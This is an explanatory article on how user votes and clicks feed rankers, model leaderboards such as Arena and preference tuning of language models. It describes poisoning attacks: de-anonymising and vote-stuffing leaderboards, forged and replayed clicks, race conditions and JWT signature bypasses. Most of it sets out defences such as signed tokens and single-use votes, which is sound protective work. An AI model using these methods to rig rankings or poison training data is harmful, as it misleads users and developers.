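# Manipulation of user feedback channels to poison preference data, and the defences against it

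## How votes and clicks become training data, and who can corrupt them

Search engines, recommender systems, chatbots and public rankings of AI models all learn from what their users do. A search engine logs which results people click, a chatbot logs the thumbs up or down that users leave under an answer, and a ranking site records which of two answers visitors prefer. These records are preference data, and the buttons and network addresses that carry them are the feedback channel. Operators have to keep that channel open to the public because they want to collect the public's judgments. This means that anyone can also submit false judgments, and enough of them will shift what the system learns. Computer scientists use the term "poisoning" for the deliberate corruption of training data.

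### From the screen to the stored record

Feedback collection begins when a server chooses and orders the items a user will see, such as ten search results or two chatbot answers. These items are the displayed set, and showing them once to one user is an impression. A well-designed server gives each impression its own identifier. When the user clicks an item or presses a button, the client (the web page or app on the user's machine) sends a request describing that action to an address on the server called an endpoint. The server stores a record, and a training or ranking job later processes the accumulated records.

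Feedback is vulnerable between the vote and the stored record. The operator's server can know which items it displayed, but the vote arrives in a request from a machine the user controls. A program can bypass the operator's web page and send a request that names any item, impression and verdict. If the server does not check the request against what it sent out, it may record an event that never happened. Operators can guard against this with a feedback token, a value that the server issues with an impression and expects back with the vote.

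### Arena, a ranking built on votes

Much of the research on manipulated votes concerns Arena, a public website that ranks language models. University researchers launched it in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, which then shortened its name to Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site, reported a total of over 3 million votes. When the company took its current name, it claimed more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month.

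A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It then draws new models for the next response, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from September 2026. Arena's *FAQ* adds that votes count towards the official ranking only if the visitor cast them while the models were anonymous. Anonymity keeps people from voting by reputation. It also makes it harder to vote dishonestly for a particular model, because the voter must first work out which answer came from it.

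The platform decides which models to pair. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated April 2026), usually gives public models equal chances of selection, with adjustments such as extra appearances for new and leading models. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) divided the weight of each vote by the probability of drawing that pair, to keep uneven selection from distorting the scores. A vote on a rare pairing therefore counts for more than a vote on a common one, whether or not the voter is sincere. The policy also requires at least 1,000 votes before a model enters the public list. A newly listed model may have little more than that, so false votes affect it most.

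The stored record holds the conversation and the vote, but the ranking job needs very little of it. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announces the open-source package that computes the site's leaderboards, and its minimal example loads three columns containing the two models' names and the winner. Those columns don't record who voted, how the request reached the server or whether the pair ever appeared on a screen, so any filtering that depends on these facts has to happen before the job runs.

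### What 100 votes do to a score

The leaderboard rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns pairwise wins and losses into one score per competitor. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The odds of A beating B are e^(a − b), so only the difference between the scores matters, and that difference is the natural logarithm of the odds. The job fits the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss.

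If two models have been compared only with each other, the gap between their scores, a − b, can be computed directly as the natural logarithm of A's wins divided by B's wins. Suppose each has 500 votes, so the gap is ln(500/500) = 0. If someone adds 100 votes for A, the gap rises to ln(600/500) = 0.18, and A's predicted chance of winning rises from 50% to 54.5%. Leaderboards usually convert such gaps to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives the conversion as 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points per Bradley-Terry unit, so the 100 added votes put A about 32 points ahead.

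A 32-point gain is large near the top of a ranking. In the sample leaderboard that LMArena printed with its package, fewer than 37 points separated second place from tenth, and such a gain would have moved the tenth model to fourth. But the 100-vote example makes manipulation look easier than it is. Adding the same 100 votes to a tie at 5,000 each gives a lead of only about 3.4 points. A real model also faces dozens of opponents, so its score depends on many more results than those from one pairing. In simulations on real vote logs, moving a leading model by a few places took anywhere from a few hundred to a few thousand votes.

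Before December 2023, Arena used the online Elo method, which updates ratings after each contest and gives recent results more weight. Arena switched to Bradley-Terry, which ignores the order of votes, because Arena had the full vote history and most models do not change over time. A burst of false votes just before an update no longer gets extra weight, but it also doesn't lose weight as newer results come in. New honest votes can dilute its effect, but the false votes stay in the calculation until the operator removes them.

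### Rankers, reward models and preference tuning

Search engines and recommenders use past clicks or votes to train a learned ranker, a model that orders items. When a user skips the first three results and clicks the fourth, the click suggests that the fourth should have ranked higher. This inference holds only if all four results were on the screen, so the record must include the displayed results as well as the click. A forged click on an item that no user saw gives the ranker false evidence of a preference.

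Makers of chatbots use feedback for preference tuning, which means changing a language model's weights with preference data. The older method first trains a reward model on comparisons to predict which answer people prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers commonly fit the reward model with the same Bradley-Terry formula, except that each score now belongs to an answer to a given prompt. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers with high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The paper's proposed method, DPO, skips the separate reward model. For each pair of answers, it raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference copy of the model.

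DPO trains on pairs of answers, but a thumbs up or down rates only one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that learns from single ratings. It takes a prompt, one answer and a label of desirable or undesirable, and makes desirable answers more probable and undesirable ones less probable. It matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and could match DPO with up to 90% fewer examples of good answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that single labels are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. They also take less effort for an attacker to supply, because one thumbs up on one false answer is a complete training example.

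Votes cast to rank models can also become training data. Arena releases some of its data to researchers, including prompts, pairings and outcomes, and its policy allows it to share conversations with companies testing unreleased models to help them improve those models. A false vote in a public dataset can be used to train a reward model that the site's operators know nothing about. Besides shifting leaderboard scores, a false vote used in training may affect how a language model responds to prompts the attacker never wrote.

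### Invalid records and dishonest votes

An invalid record is any feedback that breaks the protocol. One example is a vote for model C when the site showed the visitor answers from models A and B, which no honest client could have produced. A membership check, the server's test that the item voted for was in the displayed set, stops every such vote. A vote with an expired token is also invalid, though an honest user can send one by leaving the page open too long before voting. If the protocol allows one vote per impression, so is a replay, in which someone resends a genuine, already used request so that it counts more than once. With good logs, the server can check each record individually for these violations without knowing the sender's motives.

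Now suppose the visitor wants model A to win, recognises its style, and votes for it although B gave the better answer. This is a valid but dishonest vote. It passes every protocol check because every field in the request is correct, but it misstates the voter's real judgment. The server has no record of that judgment to compare with the vote, so an operator can only look for suspicious patterns across many votes, and these rarely establish with certainty that votes were dishonest.

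The best-known attack on Arena consists entirely of votes like this. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), the simulated attacker submits a prompt and works out whether the target model wrote either answer, a step known as de-anonymisation. The attacker then votes for or against the target if it is present and abstains otherwise. Even perfect tokens and a perfect membership check would not stop this attack. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), which studies thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on chatbot answers, uses the phrase "malicious but protocol-compliant" for the same problem.

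Vote stuffing, the submission of many judgments to shift the aggregate, often relies on scripts, but a script that obtains a genuine impression for each vote can produce entirely valid records. Feedback can also be honest but unsuitable for training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined the praise and complaints that people type in ordinary chatbot conversations and found that users tended to praise a model for answering requests it should have refused. A developer would be unwise to train on that praise, yet many of the people who typed it presumably meant it. Honest feedback contains plenty of odd judgments, so a detector that treats them as evidence of manipulation will discard feedback from real users.

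Some manipulation relies only on sincere votes, so a search for dishonest voters would miss it. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested two such strategies on public Arena data. In strategic prompting, a model's supporters vote for whichever answer is better, but they ask questions only in an area where their model excels, such as one language. In strategic nomination, someone enters extra copies of a model that usually loses to the favourite but beats the favourite's rivals, which raises the favourite's ranking.

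### What each attacker can do

An ordinary user of the web page has the least control. Hillel and colleagues define this attacker as someone who chooses the prompt and the feedback label but cannot write the answer, which always comes from the model. A prompt can still steer the model into writing false text, and in training experiments a small share of such feedback changed what models asserted. Developers had regarded user feedback as low-risk partly because users cannot write the answers. On Arena, the user also cannot choose the pair of models, and may have to submit dozens of prompts before getting the pair they want.

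A script that calls the endpoint directly avoids the tedium of voting by hand. It also bypasses the web page's limits on what a vote can contain, so it can name a model that the page did not show, reuse a token, or send the same request a thousand times. Most invalid records can be created only with this kind of direct access.

Someone with many accounts or network addresses can make their votes look like those of many people. In the early Arena data that Chiang and colleagues describe, about 90,000 users cast about 243,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each, so a single account with a thousand votes would stand out. A high vote count does not prove bad faith, however, because Arena invites people in its *FAQ* to vote as often as they like. A limit on votes per account is also much less effective against an attacker who can divide the votes among many accounts.

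Model providers have a direct interest in the rankings. Fleisig and colleagues note that rankings influence which models people use, which companies attract publicity and funding, and ultimately what developers earn. A provider also knows its own model better than any outsider does, so it could pick prompts that draw distinctive responses or train the model to give recognisable responses to certain inputs. It can also submit models, which strategic nomination requires. This puts Arena in an awkward position, because it must guard the ranking against model labs while supporting itself by selling evaluations to customers that include them.

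Unlike these attackers, an insider with write access can alter data after the server has stored it. They can change the winner of a past comparison, delete votes, or insert whole training examples, including the answer text. Token and membership checks don't prevent this because they apply when feedback arrives, so the relevant protections are permissions and audit logs. Much of the older research on poisoned preference data assumed an attacker with this kind of access, who controls both the question and the answer, so its results do not carry over directly to a member of the public who votes on answers. Hillel and colleagues ran a version of their own attack with privileged access to find the upper limit of what an ordinary user might achieve.

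## Tying each vote to what the user was shown

To run a membership check, the server must recover the displayed set when the vote arrives, perhaps hours after it sent the page. It can either store the set in a database or send it to the client in a form the client cannot alter. The support for both methods comes mainly from reasoning through the protocol, supplemented by web-security standards written mostly for logins.

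### What an unchecked endpoint lets in

Suppose a recommender logs clicks through an endpoint that accepts any item identifier. An honest client can report clicks only on items it has displayed, so each click follows an exposure, and clicks divided by exposures measures an item's appeal. A forged click increases the click count without adding an exposure. If an item has 20 clicks in 1,000 exposures, 30 forged clicks raise its click rate from 2% to 5%. An item with only ten exposures could end up with 15 clicks, an impossible rate of 150%. Calculating that rate would reveal the forgery, but a training job that uses clicks simply as positive examples never calculates it.

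If a model-ranking site's voting endpoint did not check which models the user was shown, an attacker could name both the winner and the loser. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win over a strong opponent raises a score more than a win over a weak one, so the attacker would report wins for their chosen model over the leader, even if the site had never paired the two.

Forged clicks do more damage when training corrects for uneven exposure. Items that a recommender rarely displays collect few clicks, however good they are. One remedy, inverse-probability weighting, multiplies each click by 1/p, where p is the probability that the server displays the item. If users who see an item click it with probability c, then N page views produce about N × p × c clicks. Weighting those clicks by 1/p gives N × c, which reflects the item's appeal and no longer depends on how often it was displayed.

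The cancellation works only if nobody can click an item that the server did not display. If an attacker submits a click on an item that was not displayed, the click is still weighted by 1/p, so at a display probability of 0.01, one false click counts as 100.

Suppose a site has served 10,000 pages. Item X appeared on 100 of them and received 5 clicks. Each click on X has a weight of 100, so its estimated appeal is 500/10,000, or 5%. Item Y appeared on every page and received 800 clicks, so its estimate is 8%. Five forged clicks on X double its estimate to 10% and put it ahead of Y. In a plain count of clicks, X would still trail Y by 10 to 800.

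Operators can cap the weights. In this example, a cap of 20 would reduce the weight of each forged click from 100 to 20, but it would reduce the weight of honest clicks on X by the same factor, so the site would underestimate its rare items.

### Two ways to recover the displayed set

In the stored design, the server generates a random impression identifier each time it displays a set of items. It writes a database row under that identifier with the session, the items in order, the time of issue and an expiry time. (A session lets the server recognise successive requests from one browser, usually through a cookie, a small value that the browser returns with each request.) The server then sends the client the page and the identifier, which is the whole feedback token. When the user votes, the client returns the identifier with the choice, and the server looks up the row to find out what it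 displayed.

In the signed design, the server puts the same fields in the token, so it does not need to keep a copy. It attaches a short tag computed from the fields and a secret key. When the token comes back, the server recomputes the tag from the fields it received. If someone has altered even one character, the tags will differ, and only someone with the key can compute a matching tag for the altered fields.

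The usual tag is an HMAC, a message authentication code built from a hash function. A hash function H condenses an input of any length into a short string that changes unpredictably when the input changes. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, define the tag as

tag = H(K XOR opad, H(K XOR ipad, text))

Here K is the key, padded with zeros to the block length of the hash function. XOR combines two strings bit by bit, ipad and opad are fixed strings that repeat the bytes 0x36 and 0x5C respectively, and the comma joins one string to the next. The server hashes twice and mixes in the key differently each time. The outer hash prevents an attacker from appending an item to the displayed set. If the tag were a single hash of the key followed by the text, then with many common hash functions, anyone who had a tag could add material to the end of the text and compute the matching tag without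 the key.

Krawczyk and colleagues call for random keys and strongly discourage any key shorter than the hash output, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. They allow designers to shorten the tag, but recommend keeping at least half of its bits and never fewer than 80, because short tags are easier to guess. A script that tried 1,000 tags a second would need about 25 days on average to forge one token with a 32-bit tag, and about 19 trillion years with an 80-bit tag.

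A server must sign all the fields together. If it signed the identifier and the item list separately, an attacker could combine the identifier from one page with the list from another. The server must also mark where each field ends. Otherwise, items 1 and 23 would produce the same text as items 12 and 3 ("123"), and therefore the same tag.

Developers rarely need to invent a format for this, because *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines a standard one. Its named fields include "jti" for the token's unique identifier, "iat" for its time of issue, "exp" for its expiry and "sub" for the person or thing it concerns. An operator could put the impression identifier in "jti" and define its own field for the ordered items.

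### The server's checks, in order

Suppose the server displayed items 41, 7 and 203, and a vote for item 7 arrives with a token listing those items. The server checks the token's signature first, because it can't rely on any field in the token until it has verified that it wrote them. This check rejects both invented and altered tokens. Without it, an attacker could add item 900 to the list and vote for it, and the vote would pass the check that the chosen item was displayed. An endpoint that has the client send the list of displayed items alongside the choice has the same flaw, because an attacker can write both.

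A server's signature check can be useless because each JWT names the algorithm that produced its signature, and one permitted value is "none". *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026), a draft that would replace the current guidance, describes libraries that accepted tokens marked "none" without checking any signature. Some applications rejected "none", but an attacker could get around this by writing "noNE". The draft therefore advises developers to list the algorithms they accept instead of those they reject. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, bans "none" in its current verification standard. *What's new in ASVS v5* (Yardeni, 2026) places the ban at level 1, the standard's basic tier.

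A weak key also defeats the check. An attacker who holds one genuine token can test guesses at the key on their own machine, where the server cannot detect or limit the attempts. OWASP's *JSON Web Token Cheat Sheet for Java* recommends a key of at least 64 characters from a secure random source, since nobody has to type it. If the operator also issues tokens for other purposes, such as logging in, the server needs to confirm that the token sent with a vote is for feedback. Sheffer and colleagues recommend a field naming the token's type or intended recipient.

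In the stored design, the server looks up the identifier instead of checking a signature, so security depends on how hard the identifiers are to guess. If the server numbers impressions in sequence, a user who receives number 5,000,001 can try to vote on number 5,000,002, which belongs to another user. Random 128-bit identifiers make such guessing impractical. With a million live impressions, a billion guesses would have about a 3 in a trillion trillion chance of matching any of them.

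The server next compares the token's expiry time with its own clock. Jones and colleagues require it to reject a token at or after that time, with a leeway of a few minutes at most for clocks that disagree. This stops people from saving up tokens and submitting them months later, when the items may have changed. However, their standard makes the expiry field optional, so a server can correctly verify the signature on a token that never expires. OWASP's verification standard does require applications to enforce expiry, again at level 1 in Yardeni's list.

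The server must record the time of each vote itself instead of relying on the client. The API of Algolia, a search software company, accepts a timestamp from the client along with the query identifier, the items and their positions. This timestamp can help an analyst put events in order, but if a server used it to calculate a token's age, anyone could reuse an expired token by sending an earlier time.

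The session check verifies that the browser sending the vote is the one that received the displayed set. This stops someone from collecting tokens through one account and submitting them through fifty others to make one voter look like fifty. It also stops an attacker from voting through other people's browsers. In this attack, the attacker obtains genuine tokens for displayed sets that contain a favoured item, then sets up a web page that makes each visitor's browser submit one. The votes would come from real people's sessions, although none of those people had seen the items or meant to vote.

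Security engineers call this second attack cross-site request forgery. According to *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, signing a token to prevent the attack is "unnecessary and ineffectual" unless the signature ties the token to a user, because an attacker can log in and obtain a valid signed token of their own. Y-Security's *Cross Site Request Forgery Prevention Cheat Sheet* likewise advises developers to tie each token to data from the session.

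On a site whose visitors don't log in, a cookie can identify the session. OWASP describes a suitable method for login tokens, in which the server gives the browser a random string in a protected cookie and puts a hash of that string in the token. When the browser sends the token back, the server hashes the string in the cookie and compares the result with the hash in the token. OWASP advises against using the IP address instead, because a phone's address can change during a session. Attackers can still copy their cookie to fifty machines, but all the votes will count towards one session's total.

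The server can now check that the chosen item was among those shown. Item 7 is among 41, 7 and 203, so the vote passes, while a vote for item 900 fails. Without this step, the first three checks would establish only that the voter had received some page, and anyone with a genuine token could vote for any item. When a vote names a loser as well as a winner, the server has to check both or, better, take the loser from its own record. Otherwise an attacker could vote for an item that was shown but name the top-ranked item as the loser.

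The membership check works only if the token lists just the items sent to the user. A search engine may score a hundred candidates and display ten. If the developer puts all hundred in the token, a vote for the 57th will pass even though no user saw it. Even a correct list records only what the server sent, so the server cannot determine from it whether a user with a small screen scrolled to the last item.

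The last thing to check is the item's position. Item 7 was shown in position 2, so a vote for it that reports any other position is false. A false position matters because some learned rankers correct for users looking at the top of a list more than the bottom. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a model in which the chance of a click is the item's appeal multiplied by the probability that the user examines its position. Suppose users always examine the first position but examine the tenth only one time in ten. A ranker that divides each click by the probability of examination will then count a click in tenth place as ten clicks. If the server doesn't check positions, an attacker whose favoured item appeared first can report it as tenth, and a click from an otherwise genuine impression will count ten times.

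A server can avoid the mismatch by accepting only a position from the client and looking up which item was there. In the example, the client would send "2", and the membership check would only have to confirm that the number is between 1 and 3. This suits a site that compares two unnamed models, because the client only needs to report whether the left or right answer was better. The server must keep its own record of which model was on which side. If it took that mapping from the client, an attacker could reverse any vote by swapping the sides.

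### Storage, revocation and leaked keys

The stored design needs a database write for every impression, including the many that never receive a vote. This is a small burden for a ranking site. Arena claims 60 million conversations a month, or about 1,400 a minute. If each produced one impression, stored as a 500-byte row for 30 minutes, the server would hold about 42,000 rows at a time, or 21 megabytes. A search engine that served 100,000 pages a second would need 180 million rows, or 90 gigabytes, and every machine that received votes would need fast access to them.

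The signed design moves this burden to the client, which carries the token and sends it back. This saves less than it seems to, because operators that train on clicks usually log the displayed sets for the training job anyway, although a log that is read overnight is cheaper to run than a database that has to respond to each vote immediately. None of the five checks stops someone from submitting the same valid token twice. To prevent that, the server has to store the identifiers it has already accepted, so even the signed design needs some storage.

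Tokens are easier to revoke when the server keeps impressions in a database. An operator who discovers that a script controls an account can delete that account's open impressions, and the tokens will stop working immediately. A signed token stays valid until it expires. OWASP describes this as inherent to the format and suggests a denylist, which is a table of hashes of revoked tokens. The server checks the denylist on each request and keeps each hash at least until its token expires. The operator needs a log of issued tokens to know which ones to add. Changing the signing key is quicker but also invalidates every honest user's open vote.

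A leaked key is the most serious failure of the signed design. Anyone who has the key can forge displayed sets for any item and any session they control, choose the expiry time, and pass all five checks without ever requesting a page from the server. In the stored design, an attacker would have to write false rows into the operator's database to do the same. An operator that also logs its impressions could detect tokens forged with a leaked key, because their identifiers would be missing from the log. But checking every vote against that log would recreate the stored design.

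Krawczyk and colleagues advise changing keys periodically, partly because this "limits the damage of an exposed key". With a new key each day and tokens that last an hour, the server can stop accepting the old key 25 hours after first using it. A drawback of HMAC in a large system is that every machine that can check a tag can also create one and could leak the key. OWASP mentions RSA signatures as an alternative. These use a private key to sign and a public key to check, so the machines that receive votes need no secret.

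Signed tokens can also expose information. OWASP warns that the contents of a JWT are encoded but not encrypted by default, so anyone who receives one can read it. This is harmless if the token only lists products already on the screen. But if a site hides the models' names until the user has voted, a token containing those names would let an attacker identify the models without studying their answers. Replacing each name with a permanent code would not help for long, because the site reveals the names after each vote and the attacker could soon match codes to models.

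Encrypting the token fixes most of this, but Sheffer and colleagues point out that many encryption methods reveal the length of the original text. A pair of models with long names would therefore produce a longer token than a pair with short names. Using identifiers of equal length prevents this leak. The stored design avoids it because the client receives only a random number.

The stored design seems better for most ranking sites and chatbots. For logins, OWASP similarly suggests that applications consider ordinary server-side sessions if they don't need to be fully stateless (able to handle each request without stored records). The signed design makes more sense for a service with very heavy traffic and no secrets in the displayed set.

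### How long a token should last

A short expiry time limits how many tokens an attacker can hoard. Someone who can obtain 100 tokens an hour could accumulate 2,400 under a 24-hour expiry, but only 50 under a 30-minute one. A hoard would let them cast a burst of votes when they chose, which helps most against a system that learns continuously and favours recent feedback. Expiry does not limit the sustained rate of voting, however, because an attacker who uses each token as it arrives can still cast 100 votes an hour under either limit.

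An expiry discards the votes of honest people who take their time. If those people vote differently from everyone else, perhaps because they read the answers more carefully or asked harder questions, this biases the result as well as shrinking the sample. Suppose 1,000 people honestly compare a brief answer from model A with a long one from model B. Of these, 600 decide within ten minutes, and 60% of them prefer A. The other 400 take longer, and 70% of them prefer B. With all votes counted, B wins by 520 to 480. With a ten-minute expiry, A wins by 360 to 240. On the Elo scale, B goes from 14 points ahead to 70 points behind.

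These figures are invented, and the difference between fast and slow voters will vary from site to site. An operator can measure it by setting a generous expiry at first, recording the age of each token when the vote arrives, and comparing votes cast at two minutes with votes cast at twenty. If they agree, a short expiry does little harm beyond losing some data. An operator that starts with a short limit and discards late votes without recording them can't make this comparison.

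A time limit copied from another setting could be a poor fit for votes. The sample code in OWASP's guide makes login tokens expire after 15 minutes, and a client can replace an expired one without the user noticing. But a vote that arrives after 16 minutes may come from a user who spent 15 of them reading. The few minutes of leeway that Jones and colleagues allow are for clock errors and won't help many slow readers. Starting the time limit when the last answer has finished appearing helps, since a model may take several minutes to write it. The server could also accept late votes but mark them, so that analysts can decide later whether to use them. Renewing the token while the page stays open would help slow readers too, but a script can keep a page open just as easily.

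### What a script can still do

A script that behaves like a browser can repeatedly cast votes that pass all five checks. It requests a page, receives a genuine displayed set and token, and votes for the item it is meant to promote if that item is in the set. Each vote passes because the server wrote the token, the token has not expired, the session matches, the item was in the displayed set, and the script reports the item's true position.

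The checks do force the script to make more requests. In the earlier example, an attacker could push item X past item Y with five forged requests. Once the server accepts clicks only on items it showed, the attacker has to wait for X to appear, which happens on about one page in a hundred, so five clicks take about 500 page requests. Each click still has a weight of 100 but now takes about 100 page requests, so on average the weighting no longer gives the attacker any advantage.

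A script may need only a few minutes to make 500 requests. The pages it loads also count as exposures for every other item on them. The site's total rises to 10,500 pages, and X's ten clicks now have a combined weight of 1,000, so its estimate is 9.5%. Y appeared on all 500 new pages but the script never clicked it, so its estimate falls from 8% to 7.6%, leaving X ahead, as it was when the endpoint checked nothing.

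Zuo and colleagues place a similar restriction on the attacker in their mathematical model. The attacker can change clicks only on items the system has displayed, but can still steer what the system learns. This attacker is stronger than a script, however, because it can alter every user's clicks. On a site that ranks 100 models and draws pairs evenly, each model appears in 2% of pairs, so a script would need about 50 prompts for each vote on its target. The operator has to generate two answers to every prompt, so it has a reason to limit requests per account even before it suspects manipulation.

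## Repeated submissions and the record of rejected attempts

With replay, a script needs its target to appear only once. After voting on a displayed set that includes the target, it keeps resending the same request with the same token. Every copy passes the five checks, because using a token does not change its signature, expiry time, session or list of items. At ten requests a second, a token that is valid for one hour allows 36,000 votes unless the server makes it single-use. If two models were tied at 5,000 wins each, giving all those votes to one would put it about 365 Elo points ahead. A five-minute expiry would reduce the damage but still allow 3,000 votes.

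Jones and colleagues note that applications can use a JSON Web Token's "jti" identifier to prevent replay. The field is optional, though, and helps only if the server keeps a record of the identifiers it has already accepted.

### Honest duplicates

Many repeated votes have innocent causes. Browsers usually submit votes with a type of web request called POST, and repeating a POST request may repeat its effect. A PUT request sets a value and should leave the same result however often the client sends it, a property called idempotency. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) describes the usual problem with POST. If the connection times out after a client sends a request, the client cannot tell whether the server processed it. If the server did process it and only the reply was lost, sending the request again leaves the server with two copies.

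Users also press buttons twice. A web page can disable the button after the first press, which prevents most double clicks but does not stop a script that bypasses the page.

Batch uploads can produce far more duplicates at once. Some clients save up events and send them together, and Algolia accepts up to 1,000 in a single request. If the reply to a full batch is lost, the client may resend all 1,000. Errors can also lead to duplicates. Algolia returns an error unless every event in the batch is valid. If a server with a similar rule stored the 999 valid events before reporting the bad one, a developer who fixed that event and resent the batch would duplicate the other 999. The server can avoid this by storing either the whole batch or none of it, or by checking each event separately for duplication.

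Accidental duplicates still distort the data. People with poor connections cause more retries, so their opinions would count for more than other people's. Duplicates also make a ranking look more certain than it is, because the usual margin of error assumes that each vote is a separate judgment.

A server often can't distinguish an honest retry from a replay, since two identical requests a second apart could be either. It can still tally votes correctly if it counts each one only once, because neither kind of repeat then changes the total.

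### Counting each vote once

A server can handle votes idempotently in four steps:

1. It checks the token, then takes the impression identifier from the token and the voter's identity from its own session record.
2. It tries to insert a row containing the impression, the voter and the choice into a table that allows only one row for each combination of impression and voter.
3. If the insert succeeds, the vote is new. The server counts it and confirms this to the client.
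4. If the database reports a conflict, the server reads the existing row. If the choice is the same, it repeats its first reply and counts nothing. If the choice is different, it follows the site's policy on changed votes.

The insert must be atomic, meaning that the database checks for an existing row and adds the new one in a single indivisible operation. AttestoPhoenix, a software package with replay protection for login tokens, does this with a database command that inserts a row or, if the identifier is already there, does nothing. The software then checks how many rows the command changed, which is one if the token is new and zero if someone has used it before.

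The server should store the vote in the same row that marks the impression as used, or write both in one transaction, which the database completes in full or not at all. Otherwise, the server might crash after marking the impression as used but before storing the vote. It would then reject the user's retry as a duplicate, and the vote would be lost.

The uniqueness rule has to fit the kind of feedback. On a site that compares two answers, a user is expected to vote once per impression, but someone using a search engine may honestly click three results on the same page. The search engine's rule must therefore allow one click per item for each impression and voter. Both rules should apply per impression, not per token, because if the server renews tokens while a page stays open, a per-token rule would give the user another vote with every renewal.

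Sites like Arena reveal the models' names after the vote, so it matters that the server answers a repeated submission with the first result. If the first reply was lost, the user hasn't seen the names, and an error about a duplicate vote would not help. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, an earlier version of the same draft standard, told servers to answer a retry with the result of the completed operation. Under the 2026 version, the response need only be consistent with the request having succeeded as the user intended, though that wording is still under discussion. Either version allows the server to confirm the vote and show the names again.

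### Changed votes

Some people press the wrong button, and others change their minds after rereading the answers. An operator should decide in advance whether to reject a changed vote or let it replace the original, and publish the decision.

Rejecting a second vote suits a site that reveals the models' names after voting, because the voter then knows which company's model wrote each answer and is no longer voting blind. Jena and colleagues recommend returning error 422 when a client reuses a request's identifier with different contents. To detect this, the server can compare a fingerprint of each request, such as a checksum of the whole request or of selected fields. For votes, the selected fields should include the choice but not the time on the client's clock, because otherwise an honest retry a few seconds later could look like a changed vote.

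Letting a new rating replace the old one makes more sense for a chatbot. A user may give an answer a thumbs up, discover an hour later that it was wrong, and switch to a thumbs down. The later rating is better informed, so the developer should use it. The server should still keep the earlier rating and the time of each change, so that an analyst can reverse changes that turn out to be dishonest.

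Replacing a vote means removing the old one from every total and adding the new one. If a site only added the new one, a user who kept switching between A and B would add equal numbers of wins to both, pulling any real gap between them towards a tie. A system that learns from each vote as it arrives can't easily subtract the effect of an old vote, so it may have to wait until a vote can no longer be changed before learning from it. Screening for suspicious votes should also cover changes, because otherwise someone could cast a thousand unremarkable votes, wait for them to pass, and then switch them all to one model.

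### Simultaneous requests

A common mistake is to check for a duplicate and insert the vote in separate steps. Suppose a script sends two copies of the same vote 2 milliseconds apart:

| Time | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Looks for an earlier vote and finds none | |
| 2 ms | | Looks for an earlier vote and finds none |
| 5 ms | Inserts its vote | |
| 7 ms | | Inserts its vote |

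If a script sends 50 copies of a vote quickly enough for all of them to check for an existing vote before any is inserted, all 50 count. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which operation finishes first. A developer could easily miss it in testing, since the code works correctly when requests arrive one after another. With a uniqueness rule in the database, one insert succeeds and the other 49 produce conflicts, whatever their timing.

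If a server is slow to process a request, a repeat may arrive before it has finished. Jena and colleagues recommend answering the repeat with a different error, 409, which means the client can retry the same request later.

A similar gap appears when several machines receive votes but each records only the tokens it has handled. AttestoPhoenix's *DPoP replay and nonce stores in production* warns that a replay will go unnoticed if it reaches a different machine from the original, and describes the result as no protection at all under normal conditions. That warning is fair for logins, where a single replay may do harm, but the failure is less severe for votes. With 20 machines, one token could count at most 20 times, compared with 36,000 times if no machine kept a record. Someone who collected a thousand tokens could still cast 20,000 votes with them, so the machines should share one record.

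*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, an IETF internet standard for protecting login tokens from theft, notes that strict single-use checks may not be feasible when servers share no stored data. It also notes that copies of a database can briefly lack the latest information, which makes replay possible during that time. To prevent this, all inserts for a given impression should go to the same copy of the database.

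Checking every click against a shared table may be too slow for a service that receives tens of thousands of clicks a second. If the service trains its ranker overnight, the training job can instead group the records by impression, voter and item and keep only the earliest in each group. This gives the same final count, but any totals shown during the day may include duplicates. This method also doesn't work for a system that learns from each click immediately.

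### Keys chosen by the client

An idempotency key is a value the client attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a retry. Jena and colleagues recommend a long random string. Under their draft, a server treats a request as a duplicate if it has already seen the key or, if the server also uses fingerprints, the same key and fingerprint together.

An attacker can defeat this by attaching a new key to each copy of the vote. All 36,000 requests would then look like first attempts, even though they contain the same token and the same choice. Adding the fingerprint doesn't help, because the server treats a request as a repeat only if both the key and the fingerprint match an earlier one.

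The draft aims to make requests reliable when connections fail, so this isn't a flaw in it. Its list of organisations that use such keys includes the payment companies Stripe, Adyen and PayPal. A customer who retries a payment wants to be charged only once, so the client has good reason to reuse the key. Someone stuffing votes wants every submission counted, so they have good reason to change it. For votes, the server should use the impression identifier it issued, since the client cannot replace that without failing the earlier checks.

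Client-chosen keys can still help with feedback that has no impression, such as a general comment form, because they prevent accidental duplicates. They are less useful for batches. Under the draft, a client must not reuse a key with different contents, so a developer who corrects one event in a batch of 1,000 must resend the batch with a new key. The server could not then recognise the other 999 events from the key alone.

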